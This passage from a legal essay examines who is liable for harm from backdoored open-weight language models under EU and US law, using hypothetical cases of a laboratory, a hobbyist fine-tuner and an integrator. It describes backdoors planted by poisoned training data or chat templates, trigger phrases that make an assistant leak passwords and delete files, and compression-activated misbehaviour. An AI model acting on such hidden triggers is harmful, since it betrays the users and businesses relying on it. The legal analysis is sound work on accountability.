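Whether such a release qualifies depends partly on what counts as a model's source code. The engineer in Case B fine-tuned the laboratory's model with only the weights and her own German correspondence, so inno3 goes too far in claiming that nobody can modify weights without the information used to produce them. But she could not study how the model came to behave as it does. Recital 14 mentions the freedom to study software, which matters a great deal for finding backdoors. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) recounts how, in 2024,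 a volunteer spotted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on almost every Linux computer, before it spread widely. An outsider who reads a weights file has no comparable chance of spotting a backdoor.

A laboratory can reply that the exclusion exists to encourage innovation and research, and that free weights do this even without the training data. It can also cite Article 53(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That article relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and usage information are public, even if the training data is not. *Open Source and AI*, inno3's series of articles on these laws, calls this a minimalist definition. A court might apply the same definition under the PLD, but the European Commission states that its guidelines on the AI Act apply to no other EU law.

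Restrictive licences are a clearer problem. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat user thresholds of this kind and bans on commercial use as incompatible with an open-source licence. They accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. Recital 14 of the PLD likewise requires a licence that gives these freedoms to "anyone", so a court would probably reach similar results.

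Whether a model counts as open source matters less under the PLD than the debate about definitions suggests. A manufacturer also escapes liability under Article 11(1)(a) if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, both of which require commercial activity. A hobbyist who forbids commercial use of her model, and so fails the definition of open source, can still avoid strict liability this way. A company that supplies a model commercially is liable however permissive its licence. Open-source status mainly helps when it is unclear whether the supply is commercial, because under recital 14 courts should not treat an upload to an open repository as commercial by itself.

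### When a free release is commercial

Under Article 4(7), a supply can be commercial "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and Recital 26 gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a supply is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. According to the Commission's draft CRA guidance of March 2026, relevant factors include how regularly the supplier provides such products and what it intends.

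The engineer in Case B is the easy example. She publishes her German version for nothing under the Apache licence, earns nothing from it and uses it in her spare time. The PLD does not apply to her. A donation button on her page should not change this. The draft CRA guidance treats donations as a price, however, where only donors receive the current version or its security fixes, and a court applying the PLD could well take the same view. If she offered her newest models only to people who paid five euros a month, she would be running a small business and could be strictly liable for a backdoor that she had no way to find. (She might still escape if the unmodified part of the model caused the damage, but that depends on the rules for modifiers.)

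A university that publishes a model alongside a research paper should also be exempt. Recital 14 presumes that non-profit organisations supply open-source software outside a business context, unless the facts show a commercial activity. But public funding does not guarantee an exemption. In 2001 the Court of Justice held that a Danish hospital authority could be liable for a defective fluid that ruined a donor kidney, even though the hospital's own pharmacy had made the fluid and taxpayers had paid for the treatment. Recital 26 likewise covers products made for a publicly funded service. A university that gave its model to local clinics as part of such a service would therefore be at greater risk of liability than one that only uploaded it.

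Most of the best-known open-weight models come from companies, so a company's free model is the most important example. Suppose the laboratory in Case A publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 and charges businesses to use a larger model on its servers. It releases new free models several times a year because developers who learn on them often become paying customers.

The laboratory can argue that the weights are free and that anyone can use them without becoming a customer. Recital 14 partly supports this argument, since uploading to a repository is not commercial in itself. But the laboratory regularly supplies these models, through employees, to win business. That seems much closer to a sponsorship campaign than to a volunteer's contribution, so the better view is that the PLD applies. The laboratory's best counter-argument comes from the CRA.

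The last example is a gated download. Many laboratories ask for a name, an email address and an employer before releasing a file on Hugging Face. Recital 14 treats software as commercial when the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data exclusively to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A laboratory that adds the addresses to its marketing list, or gives them to its sales team even once, therefore falls under the PLD. If it kept them only to warn people about a backdoor, it would have a good argument for exemption. Keeping a record of who accepted the licence is harder to describe as improving security.

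A victim may still be able to sue in negligence because, as Hacker and Holweg note, national law on fault applies whether or not the PLD covers a person. They also argue that breaches of the AI Act can support damages claims in countries such as Germany, where people can sue over the breach of a law meant to protect them. The exclusion spares the engineer from paying for a defect she could not have found, but not from a negligence claim if she ignored a warning about the laboratory's model.

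### Three exemptions that do not match

The AI Act and the CRA also relax their rules for open-source software, but under different conditions. As inno3 notes, the same developer can be exempt under one law and subject to another. It summarises the tests as commercial activity under the CRA, licence and publication under the AI Act, and free provision under the PLD. Its description of the PLD test is slightly misleading, because giving software away is not enough to qualify for that exemption.

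The AI Act's exemption is narrow. Qualifying providers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Several large open-weight models may therefore not qualify.

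Under the European Commission's AI Act guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. Charging for commercial use counts, and so does hosting the model only on the provider's own website and showing advertisements there. Selling optional support or a premium version does not count if the free model remains fully usable, so the laboratory in Case A could sell its larger model and keep the exemption. Collecting personal data counts unless the provider uses it only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. The PLD's exception is broader because it also allows uses that improve compatibility or interoperability.

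The exemption does not protect a laboratory from damages claims, but it can make such a claim slightly harder to prove. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the PLD, a court presumes that a product is defective if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Bertuzzi suggests that a provider's failure to tell integrators about a model's limitations might trigger this presumption. That failure could not trigger it against a laboratory that the exemption frees from the duty to tell them.

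The CRA is more lenient towards companies than the PLD appears to be. Under its recital 18, supplying open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. According to Orrick's summary, the July 2026 guidance applies this even where the company sells an almost identical paid version, and treats the free version as a separate product that the company has not placed on the market.

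However, the CRA does cover free software through which the company earns money from other products or services. The draft guidance's example is a free VPN application that sells access to extra servers. Model weights are more like another example in the draft, a free programming library that its publisher also uses in a paid product. The draft treats the library as outside the market. On that reasoning, the laboratory in Case A would at most be an open-source steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, report certain incidents and cooperate with the authorities, but the European Commission confirms that they face no administrative fines under the CRA.

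Until the Court of Justice rules, the laboratory cannot safely assume that an exemption from the CRA also protects it from the customer's claim under the PLD. It could argue that the PLD should follow the CRA, since both laws use the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" and a release can hardly be commercial under one but not the other. This argument is serious, particularly because the PLD's recitals favour consistency with other product laws. But the European Parliament and Council adopted both laws on the same day, 23 October 2024, and included the sentence about unmonetised software only in the CRA's recitals. The laws also have different purposes, since the CRA sets duties for developers and the PLD decides who pays an injured person.

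The CRA's leniency also applies only to open-source software, which must have publicly available source code. There is a dispute over what counts as a model's source code. If weights without training data do not qualify, the free model loses the benefit of recital 18, and the laboratory could have the full duties of a manufacturer.

The table shows the likely results for the four examples, assuming the weights count as open source. "Light duties" means those of a steward.

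| Release | PLD: strict liability to victims | AI Act: documentation duties | CRA: security duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's free fine-tune | No | No | No |
| University's free research model | Probably not | No, if the licence allows commercial use and there is no systemic risk | Light duties at most |
| Company's free model that promotes a paid service | Probably yes | No, unless the model has systemic risk | Probably light duties at most |
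| Gated model whose user data serves marketing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The CRA also covers less software than the PLD. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the adopted guidance, the CRA covers software that runs on the user's side and generally leaves out software the user only accesses remotely. The PLD covers both. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems under the CRA since 11 September 2026, but most CRA duties begin only on 11 December 2027.

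### Whether American courts treat weights as a product

American law has no open-source exclusion like the PLD's. A victim who relies on strict liability must show that the weights are a product and that the defendant distributed them commercially. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if they are distributed and used in a way sufficiently similar to tangible personal property, but services cannot.

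Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a formula for deciding which defendants to release before trial was not one. The mother of a man allegedly killed by a defendant released using the formula had sued the charitable foundation that developed it. The court ruled against her because the formula had not been distributed commercially and was nothing like tangible property. Both reasons would help a university or hobbyist that had published weights.

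*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is more helpful to victims. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal district court in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which suggests that a model inside an app may count as a product. At that early stage, the court decided only that the claims could go forward, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

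Judges in the large American lawsuits over social media and teenagers have taken a similar approach, asking whether each feature works like a physical product or conveys ideas. By that test, the backdoor in Case A is a strong candidate for product liability, because the customer's complaint is that the assistant sent passwords to a stranger and deleted files, not that it expressed harmful ideas. A model that persuaded someone to adopt a dangerous diet would raise much harder questions about free speech.

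The laboratory's better defence is that it did not sell anything. Strict liability normally applies only to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. But a business can distribute commercially without charging. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court applied strict liability to a free sample of a hair product because its supplier hoped to profit from later sales. A free model that attracts customers to a paid service closely resembles such a sample. The engineer in Case B expects no later sales, so an American court would almost certainly apply only negligence law to her.

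### Whether a licence disclaimer binds an injured stranger

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both disclaim warranties and contain terms meant to exclude liability in contract and in tort (which includes negligence and product liability). The Apache licence makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

These terms can seriously weaken the integrator's claim against the laboratory. The integrator downloaded the model under the licence, and its own losses are likely to be financial, such as refunds and lost sales. Choi, citing earlier research, notes that since the mid-1990s American courts have mainly let contract terms govern software losses when nobody was physically injured.

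The customer, by contrast, never downloaded the weights, never saw the licence and got nothing from the laboratory in return for giving up her rights. A contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who did not agree to it, so a disclaimer on the laboratory's page should not bar her claim, even if the integrator accepted it. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, disclaimers do not defeat product claims for personal injury even when the injured person agreed to them.

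The integrator's terms of service could change this if they also waived the customer's claims against the companies that supplied the assistant's components. If she accepted those terms, an American court might enforce the waiver in the laboratory's favor where her loss was purely financial, but would be less likely to do so if she had been physically hurt or the clause was grossly unfair. In the EU, the waiver could not defeat a PLD claim, because Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract.

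When a stranger brings a claim, the disclaimer is perhaps more useful as evidence. The laboratory can argue that it told developers to test the model before connecting it to anything important, and that a careful developer would have done so. This may help show that the laboratory took reasonable care, but it does not help much if no reasonable test would have found the backdoor.

### Choi's comparison with charitable immunity

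For much of American history, many courts refused to let people sue charities for negligence. A patient injured by a charitable hospital might get nothing, because the hospital did good work and needed its money for other patients. Most states abandoned this rule, known as charitable immunity, during the twentieth century. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the special treatment of open-source AI revives it. People assume that a laboratory that gives its model away should not have to pay when the model hurts someone. In Choi's view, neither generosity nor the public benefit of a donation has ever been a good reason to excuse carelessness.

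*Tainted Source Code* develops the comparison through food and blood. At common law, a person who gave away spoiled food could be liable just like a person who sold it, even if the motive was charitable. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The US federal law on food donations, for instance, protects people who donate in good faith, but not if they are grossly negligent. Choi proposes a similar combination of liability and limited safe harbours for code. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, reaches a related conclusion about generative AI and would reserve a safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

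Choi also objects to the usual alternative of holding commercial vendors responsible and sparing the volunteers whose code they use. The White House took that position in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. Choi considers it impractical because vendors depend on far more open-source code than they can inspect. In one audit he cites, 96 percent of codebases contained open-source components. His argument is stronger for backdoors in weights, because in Case A only the laboratory could have read the contractor's training examples.

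The best reply is that the PLD exclusion is narrower than charitable immunity, which protected a charity even when its negligence had injured someone. The exclusion removes only strict liability, so a careless volunteer can still be liable under national law. Choi himself defends a duty of due care, which demands much less of an unpaid engineer than a guarantee that a model has no undetectable defects. Someone who earns nothing from a model cannot raise its price to pay for insurance, and may not own enough to compensate even one victim. It is also more practical to hold the integrator liable, because it chose to give the assistant access to passwords and can charge its customers for the risk.

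This reply is persuasive for the engineer in Case B, but much less so for the laboratory in Case A, which releases free models to sell paid ones and can insure itself against the losses. Courts could hold such a laboratory liable without rejecting charitable immunity, because it is not acting as a charity. Under existing law, they could treat its free release as commercial and keep the exclusion for people who really are giving something away. The fear that liability would make laboratories stop releasing weights is a separate argument about incentives, and a court would have to be careful not to let it influence the decision about what counts as a commercial activity.

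## When someone who changes or builds in a model is treated as its maker

If the engineer in Case B charges subscribers five euros a month for her newest models, the open-source exclusion no longer protects her. But strict liability under the PLD falls mainly on manufacturers, and the laboratory trained the model. Whether the customer can sue her as a manufacturer depends on what she changed and whose name she used. The integrator can't argue that someone else is the manufacturer of the assistant, because it made the assistant itself.

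### Putting a name on someone else's model

Under Article 4(10) of the PLD, "manufacturer" covers anyone who develops or produces a product and anyone who presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule in the 1985 directive to a coffee machine that had caused a house fire in Finland. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine, but it carried the Philips name with the parent company's permission, and the court held that this was enough to treat the parent as its maker.

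A company that downloads the laboratory's model, renames it and supplies it commercially is in much the same position as Philips, even if it has not changed the weights. The engineer's position is less clear, because the model hub automatically puts her account name in front of the model's name, and her page says that the model is based on the laboratory's. Her account name therefore looks more like a seller's name than a manufacturer's brand. If she invented a brand and left out where the model came from, she would probably count as its manufacturer.

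The laboratory's name on the page cannot make it liable in Case C. Under recital 36, a person is responsible for a name that they put on the product or authorised someone else to put there. The laboratory did neither, because an attacker labelled the poisoned file as an official release.

### When a change is substantial

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer. Under Article 4(18), a change is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

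The engineer's German fine-tuning alters the model's performance. But the laboratory published the weights so that people could fine-tune them, and any serious risk assessment would have covered that. The same is true of compression. Neither change is likely to make her a manufacturer under this test.

Removing a model's safety filters is harder to classify because it clearly increases the risk, but the laboratory may well have predicted in its assessment that somebody would do it. If predicting a change were enough to make it foreseen, fewer modifiers would count as manufacturers when a laboratory was more candid about misuse. A court could avoid this result by treating a change as foreseen only if the manufacturer had assessed it and designed the product to remain acceptably safe afterwards.

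People who fine-tune a model can also weaken its safety features without intending to, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. For example, the engineer's letters might make the model slightly more likely to help with fraud. If the laboratory had not foreseen that, a court might call her modification substantial because of a risk unrelated to the backdoor.

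The test works better when the modifier's own data is poisoned. Suppose the laboratory's model was clean and somebody planted the backdoor in the letters the engineer used for fine-tuning. The laboratory had foreseen German fine-tuning but not a model that leaks passwords, and the leak is plainly a new hazard. The engineer would then be the manufacturer of the modified model, even though she did not know she had added a backdoor.

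### Which part of a neural network a change affects

Article 11(1)(g) gives a substantial modifier a defence that the original manufacturer lacks. She is not liable if she proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that her modification did not affect. A garage that fits a new engine, for example, is not liable for a defect in the brakes that the engine did not affect. A neural network has no obvious parts like these, because each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many behaviours.

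A literal reading of the defence would hardly ever help the engineer. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight and compression rounds them, so she has left little in the file unchanged. If she had published only an adapter, she could point to billions of original weights that she had not altered. The customer would have received much the same model either way, and it would be strange if her liability depended on the file format.

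It makes more sense to ask whether she affected the behaviour that caused the damage. In Case B, she could run the laboratory's original with the trigger phrase. If the original also sends the passwords to a stranger, and does so about as often as her version, the defect has nothing to do with her work. This test takes little effort once investigators know the trigger, provided she has kept a copy of the original. It also fits recital 39's stated aim of apportioning risk fairly. The PLD's definition of a component includes intangible items, so a part need not be physical. This helps answer the objection that a behaviour is not naturally called a "part".

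The test will not always favour the modifier. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision but misbehave after compression with standard tools. If the laboratory's model had been trained this way, the engineer's compression would have triggered the harmful behaviour. The attacker would still have planted that behaviour, but the engineer could not say that her modification had left it unaffected, so she would have to rely instead on the development risk defence.

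The customer might argue that fine-tuning is development, which would make the engineer an ordinary manufacturer who had used the laboratory's model as a component. She could not then rely on the modifier's defence in Article 11(1)(g). This argument is probably too broad. Almost anyone who makes a substantial modification develops something, so there would be little reason to have a separate rule for modifiers. The argument is more convincing when someone merges several models into one that no longer has a single original.

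### Whether an open licence is consent to every change

Article 8(2) applies only to changes outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a modification is within the laboratory's control if the laboratory "authorises or consents to" it. The Apache licence expressly lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result, so the engineer can argue that she acted with the laboratory's consent and is not a manufacturer under this rule.

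Article 11(2)(d) prevents a manufacturer from arguing that a defect arose after release if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control. If a licence counts as consent, the laboratory could be strictly liable even in Case C, where an attacker took its clean model and poisoned it.

The wording gives the engineer some support. A licence is an authorisation in the ordinary sense, and the definition expressly includes substantial modifications. The European Parliament and Council did limit the idea of consent in recital 18. A manufacturer does not consent to integration or interconnection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. But that sentence does not mention modification, and a licence does more than fail to prohibit something. It grants a permission that copyright law would otherwise withhold. (It is doubtful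 whether copyright protects weights at all. If it does not, the licence permits only what people could do anyway, and the argument loses much of its force.)

The laboratory has the better case. The definition refers to "the modification of the product", which suggests a particular change that the manufacturer has agreed to. Recital 18 gives the example of an appliance maker that agrees to another company's software updates for its appliance. By contrast, the laboratory never hears of most of the models that people derive from its own, and it cannot inspect or withdraw them. Every open-source licence permits modification, so on the engineer's reading Article 8(2) would almost never apply to open-source software. A commercial modifier could add a backdoor through carelessness and leave the original author strictly liable for it.

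A laboratory can still bring someone else's version within its control by specifically authorising it, for example by publishing the engineer's model on its own page as the official German edition. Linking to the model in a list of community versions is closer to recommending a brand, which is not enough for integration under recital 18. Some licences, though not Apache 2.0, also forbid malicious uses, so even on the engineer's reading they may not authorise what the attacker did in Case C. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these points.

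Being able to supply updates gives the laboratory some control over its own model, but not over the engineer's, because it cannot replace the file in her account.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, so there has to be a test for when someone who modifies a model counts as a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

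A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose the engineer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which would be a very large collection of letters:

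6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Her fine-tuning uses 100 million tokens, and she would need 5 trillion, 50,000 times as many, to reach the threshold. Yet 100 million tokens are more than enough to teach a model a new style, weaken its safety training or plant a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 420,000 tokens of poisoned text were enough to plant one. Rewriting a chat template to insert secret instructions requires no training.

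The threshold therefore measures how much work a modifier did, not how dangerous the result is. The European Commission set it high so that most people who fine-tune models would have no duties as providers. Even those who exceed it need only document their own changes and new training data. This is sensible for a documentation rule. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers are numerous, range from individuals to large corporations, and may lack the information about the underlying model needed to identify its risks.

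A court in a damages case should reject the argument, which a commercial modifier will still be tempted to make, that a change fifty thousand times too small to meet the AI Act threshold cannot be substantial under the PLD. The guidelines are not binding and only address who counts as a provider of a model under the AI Act. The PLD's fallback test concerns performance and risk, and a small amount of training can have a large effect on both.

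Under the CRA, whether a change is a substantial modification also depends on its effect. According to Orrick, the European Commission's criteria for software updates are whether the update alters the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. Even a short poisoned chat template would qualify. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer under the CRA, but if the security of the product as a whole is unaffected, their duties cover only the parts they modified. In that case, they need not repeat tests on the rest.

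Because Article 4(18) of the PLD refers to product safety law, courts may eventually apply the CRA's test in damages cases too. A modification that was substantial under the CRA would then be substantial under the PLD, even if the laboratory had foreseen it. Until most of the CRA applies in December 2027, however, courts are more likely to use the PLD's own test or the similar one in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation.

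### Altered products and components in American law

In the United States, a commercial modifier or redistributor has less to gain by arguing that it did not make the model. Under the traditional rule, every commercial distributor of a defective product is strictly liable for it, including shops that sold it unopened. Many states have since passed statutes that protect innocent sellers, often only if the victim can sue the manufacturer. Those statutes usually do not protect a seller who altered the product. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a company that distributes another's product as its own is also liable as if it were the manufacturer.

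Alteration matters more to the original maker's liability. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the 1965 text that many states used as a basis for their law, requires that the product reach the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after the factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the altered design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, hold the maker liable if it could have foreseen the change.

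This doctrine protects the laboratory in Case C under either approach, because its own release was not defective. It does not protect the laboratory in Case B, because the backdoor was in the model when the laboratory released it, and the engineer's German letters neither added nor removed it. The approaches differ most when somebody removes a model's safety filters and this harms a user. A New York court might not hold the laboratory liable, while a New Jersey court would ask whether the laboratory should have expected the removal. Even in New York, a maker may have to warn about dangerous alterations that it can foresee, as the state's highest court held in 1998 after an employer removed the guard from a meat grinder.

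The laboratory could also argue in its defence that it supplied only a component. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in designing the component into a product that became defective as a result. In 1996 a federal appeals court used this doctrine to protect DuPont, which had sold Teflon to a company that made jaw implants. The implants broke down and injured patients, but the Teflon itself was not defective.

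An ordinary open-weight model is rather like the Teflon. It sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an email, but an integrator that gives it access to a bank account has made its own design decision. A model with a backdoor is different because it is defective before anyone builds it into anything, so the component-parts doctrine should not help the laboratory in Cases A and B. If the laboratory's staff had also helped the integrator connect the model to its customers' passwords, the customer would have a second way to sue the laboratory.

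The PLD divides responsibility similarly. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer is not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. The laboratory could argue that the assistant should never have been able to read passwords and send email without permission. That is fair criticism of the integrator, but the assistant's design does not explain why the model tried to disclose the passwords.

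### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, would create federal product liability claims for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for products that were unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed.

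Under the bill, a deployer who makes a substantial modification is liable as a developer, and the original developer is not strictly liable for harm that the modification alone caused. A deployer is someone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. A modification is substantial if the deployer makes it deliberately, the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it, and it alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. Changes that only reduce a risk do not count.

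The engineer in Case B does not fit these definitions neatly. The laboratory's licence authorised her changes, which seems to rule out a substantial modification. She is a deployer only because she ran the model herself, since publishing a file may not count as using or operating it. But the bill defines "design" to include fine-tuning and the choice of training data, and anyone who designs an AI system is a developer. She may therefore become a developer by fine-tuning the model, whether or not her modification was substantial. The bill has no exception for unpaid work, so it could make a hobbyist strictly liable where the PLD would not.

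Someone who uploads an unchanged copy is much harder to classify. Suppose a student copies the attacker's poisoned file from one hub to another without running it. The student has not designed, coded or modified anything and does not operate the model for anyone. The bill also counts a person who "produces" or "owns" an AI system as a developer, but its drafters are very unlikely to have meant owning a copy of a file. The student would probably face only an ordinary negligence claim under state law. The same would be true of a company that republished thousands of models without running or altering them.

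Integrators would be better off than in Europe, at least when the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. Under the bill, a court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer is a party to the case and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then seek to recover the money from it. This exception would matter a great deal for open-weight models. In Case C, nobody can find the attacker, so the customer could recover from the integrator as if it had poisoned the model itself. An integrator that uses a Chinese laboratory's model would run a similar risk.

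The bill is meant to reduce that risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint a US agent before making a product available in the country. This is reasonable for a large laboratory, but read literally, the requirement would also apply to a German hobbyist uploading a model to a public hub.

The AI LEAD Act would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably, so the disclaimers in open-source licences might not hold. It would also cover models already in circulation. Durbin and Hawley explain in their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that it would apply to every lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

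None of this is law. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, became co-sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. But in June BillTrack50, a similar service, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a separate draft to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

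### Whether Congress might remove state claims

American product liability and negligence law is mostly state law, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". If Congress did this for AI without creating a federal claim in its place, the customer could lose her case against the laboratory before anyone had examined the model.

Congress came closest to overriding state law on AI in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to an analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee, the ban would also have barred product liability claims, because the Supreme Court has treated such claims as a form of regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

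Later proposals are narrower. A draft House bill of June 2026 would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not generally applicable laws. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the act preserves generally applicable laws. An ordinary negligence or product liability claim should fall within that exception. A state statute that specifically made AI developers strictly liable for backdoors would be more vulnerable under the June draft.

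In September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft's effect on damages claims would depend on how it defines a state AI law.

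A federal law can block state claims even when its wording preserves them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that the Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to displace traditional state powers, but that much depends on the details of each statute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car safety law expressly preserved common-law claims. The Supreme Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between safety systems. If a future regulator let laboratories choose how to test for backdoors, a laboratory could similarly argue that federal law blocks state claims over its choice.

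As of early December 2026, no federal statute removes the customer's state tort claims over a backdoored model. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the president cannot abolish state tort law by order.

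### The company that ships a downloaded model

Suppose the integrator is a company with thirty employees that sells its assistant to 20,000 households in Germany. It uses the engineer's free model, and she is again a hobbyist who earns nothing from it. The contractor's trigger phrase reaches 400 customers, who each spend €1,500 recovering deleted files, for a total of €600,000.

The PLD makes the company liable for the whole product, even if the defect lies entirely in a file it downloaded for free. Under Article 8(1), a product's manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that was built in under its control. Recital 15 applies this to free software whose author is exempt, so customers can recover from the company that put the software into a commercial product, but not from the author.

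Many programs for running models at home download the weights when the user first starts them. Leaving the model out of the package in this way should not free the company from liability if it advertises the assistant as including the model. Recital 50 describes a smart television that the seller presents as including a video application, although the buyer has to download it from another company's website. The television's manufacturer is still liable if the application is defective.

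The result changes if the company sells an assistant without a model and lets customers choose any model from a hub. Under recital 18, the company does not consent to an integration merely by making it possible. A customer who installs one of the Mir2k files would have no claim against the company for the defect in that file. But she could still argue that the assistant itself was defective because it let an unknown model run commands without asking her. That claim would often be strong, because a product's defectiveness depends partly on the other products that people will foreseeably use with it.

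The company has more responsibilities if it controls updates. If it learns that the model is poisoned and can replace it remotely but doesn't, it cannot escape liability by arguing that the danger emerged only after the sale, because Article 11(2)(c) removes that exemption where a product lacks an update needed to keep it safe. If the company promptly sends a corrected model and a customer carelessly refuses to install it, a court may reduce or deny her compensation.

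After paying €600,000, the company can use Article 14 to seek the money from other businesses liable for the same damage, under the rules of national law, but the engineer is not one of them. The company has a better claim against the laboratory if the laboratory's free release was commercial, because the backdoor was already in its weights. However, the company took the engineer's model subject to the laboratory's licence, which excludes liability, and the PLD's ban on such terms protects injured people, not businesses. The outcome would depend largely on how German courts treat the licence, since German law is strict about exclusions of liability in standard terms.

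Under Article 12(2), an integrator has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. A start-up therefore keeps this protection for its early models even if it later grows large, but a ten-person laboratory owned by a large technology group may never have had it.

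It is unclear whether the general disclaimer in an Apache licence amounts to such a waiver, because it excludes the licensee's claims for damages without mentioning recourse. A small laboratory would be wise to add a sentence that expressly waives recourse. Larger companies can probably obtain waivers too wherever national law allows it, since Article 14 leaves recourse to national law and the rule does not prohibit this. Whether the company is small or large, a valid waiver leaves the integrator with the loss and does not affect the customer's claim.

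The company's best protection is to choose and check its models carefully. From December 2027, Article 13(5) of the CRA will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in components from others, including free open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance, an integrator does not become responsible for the CRA compliance of each open-source component, but its own product must comply in full.

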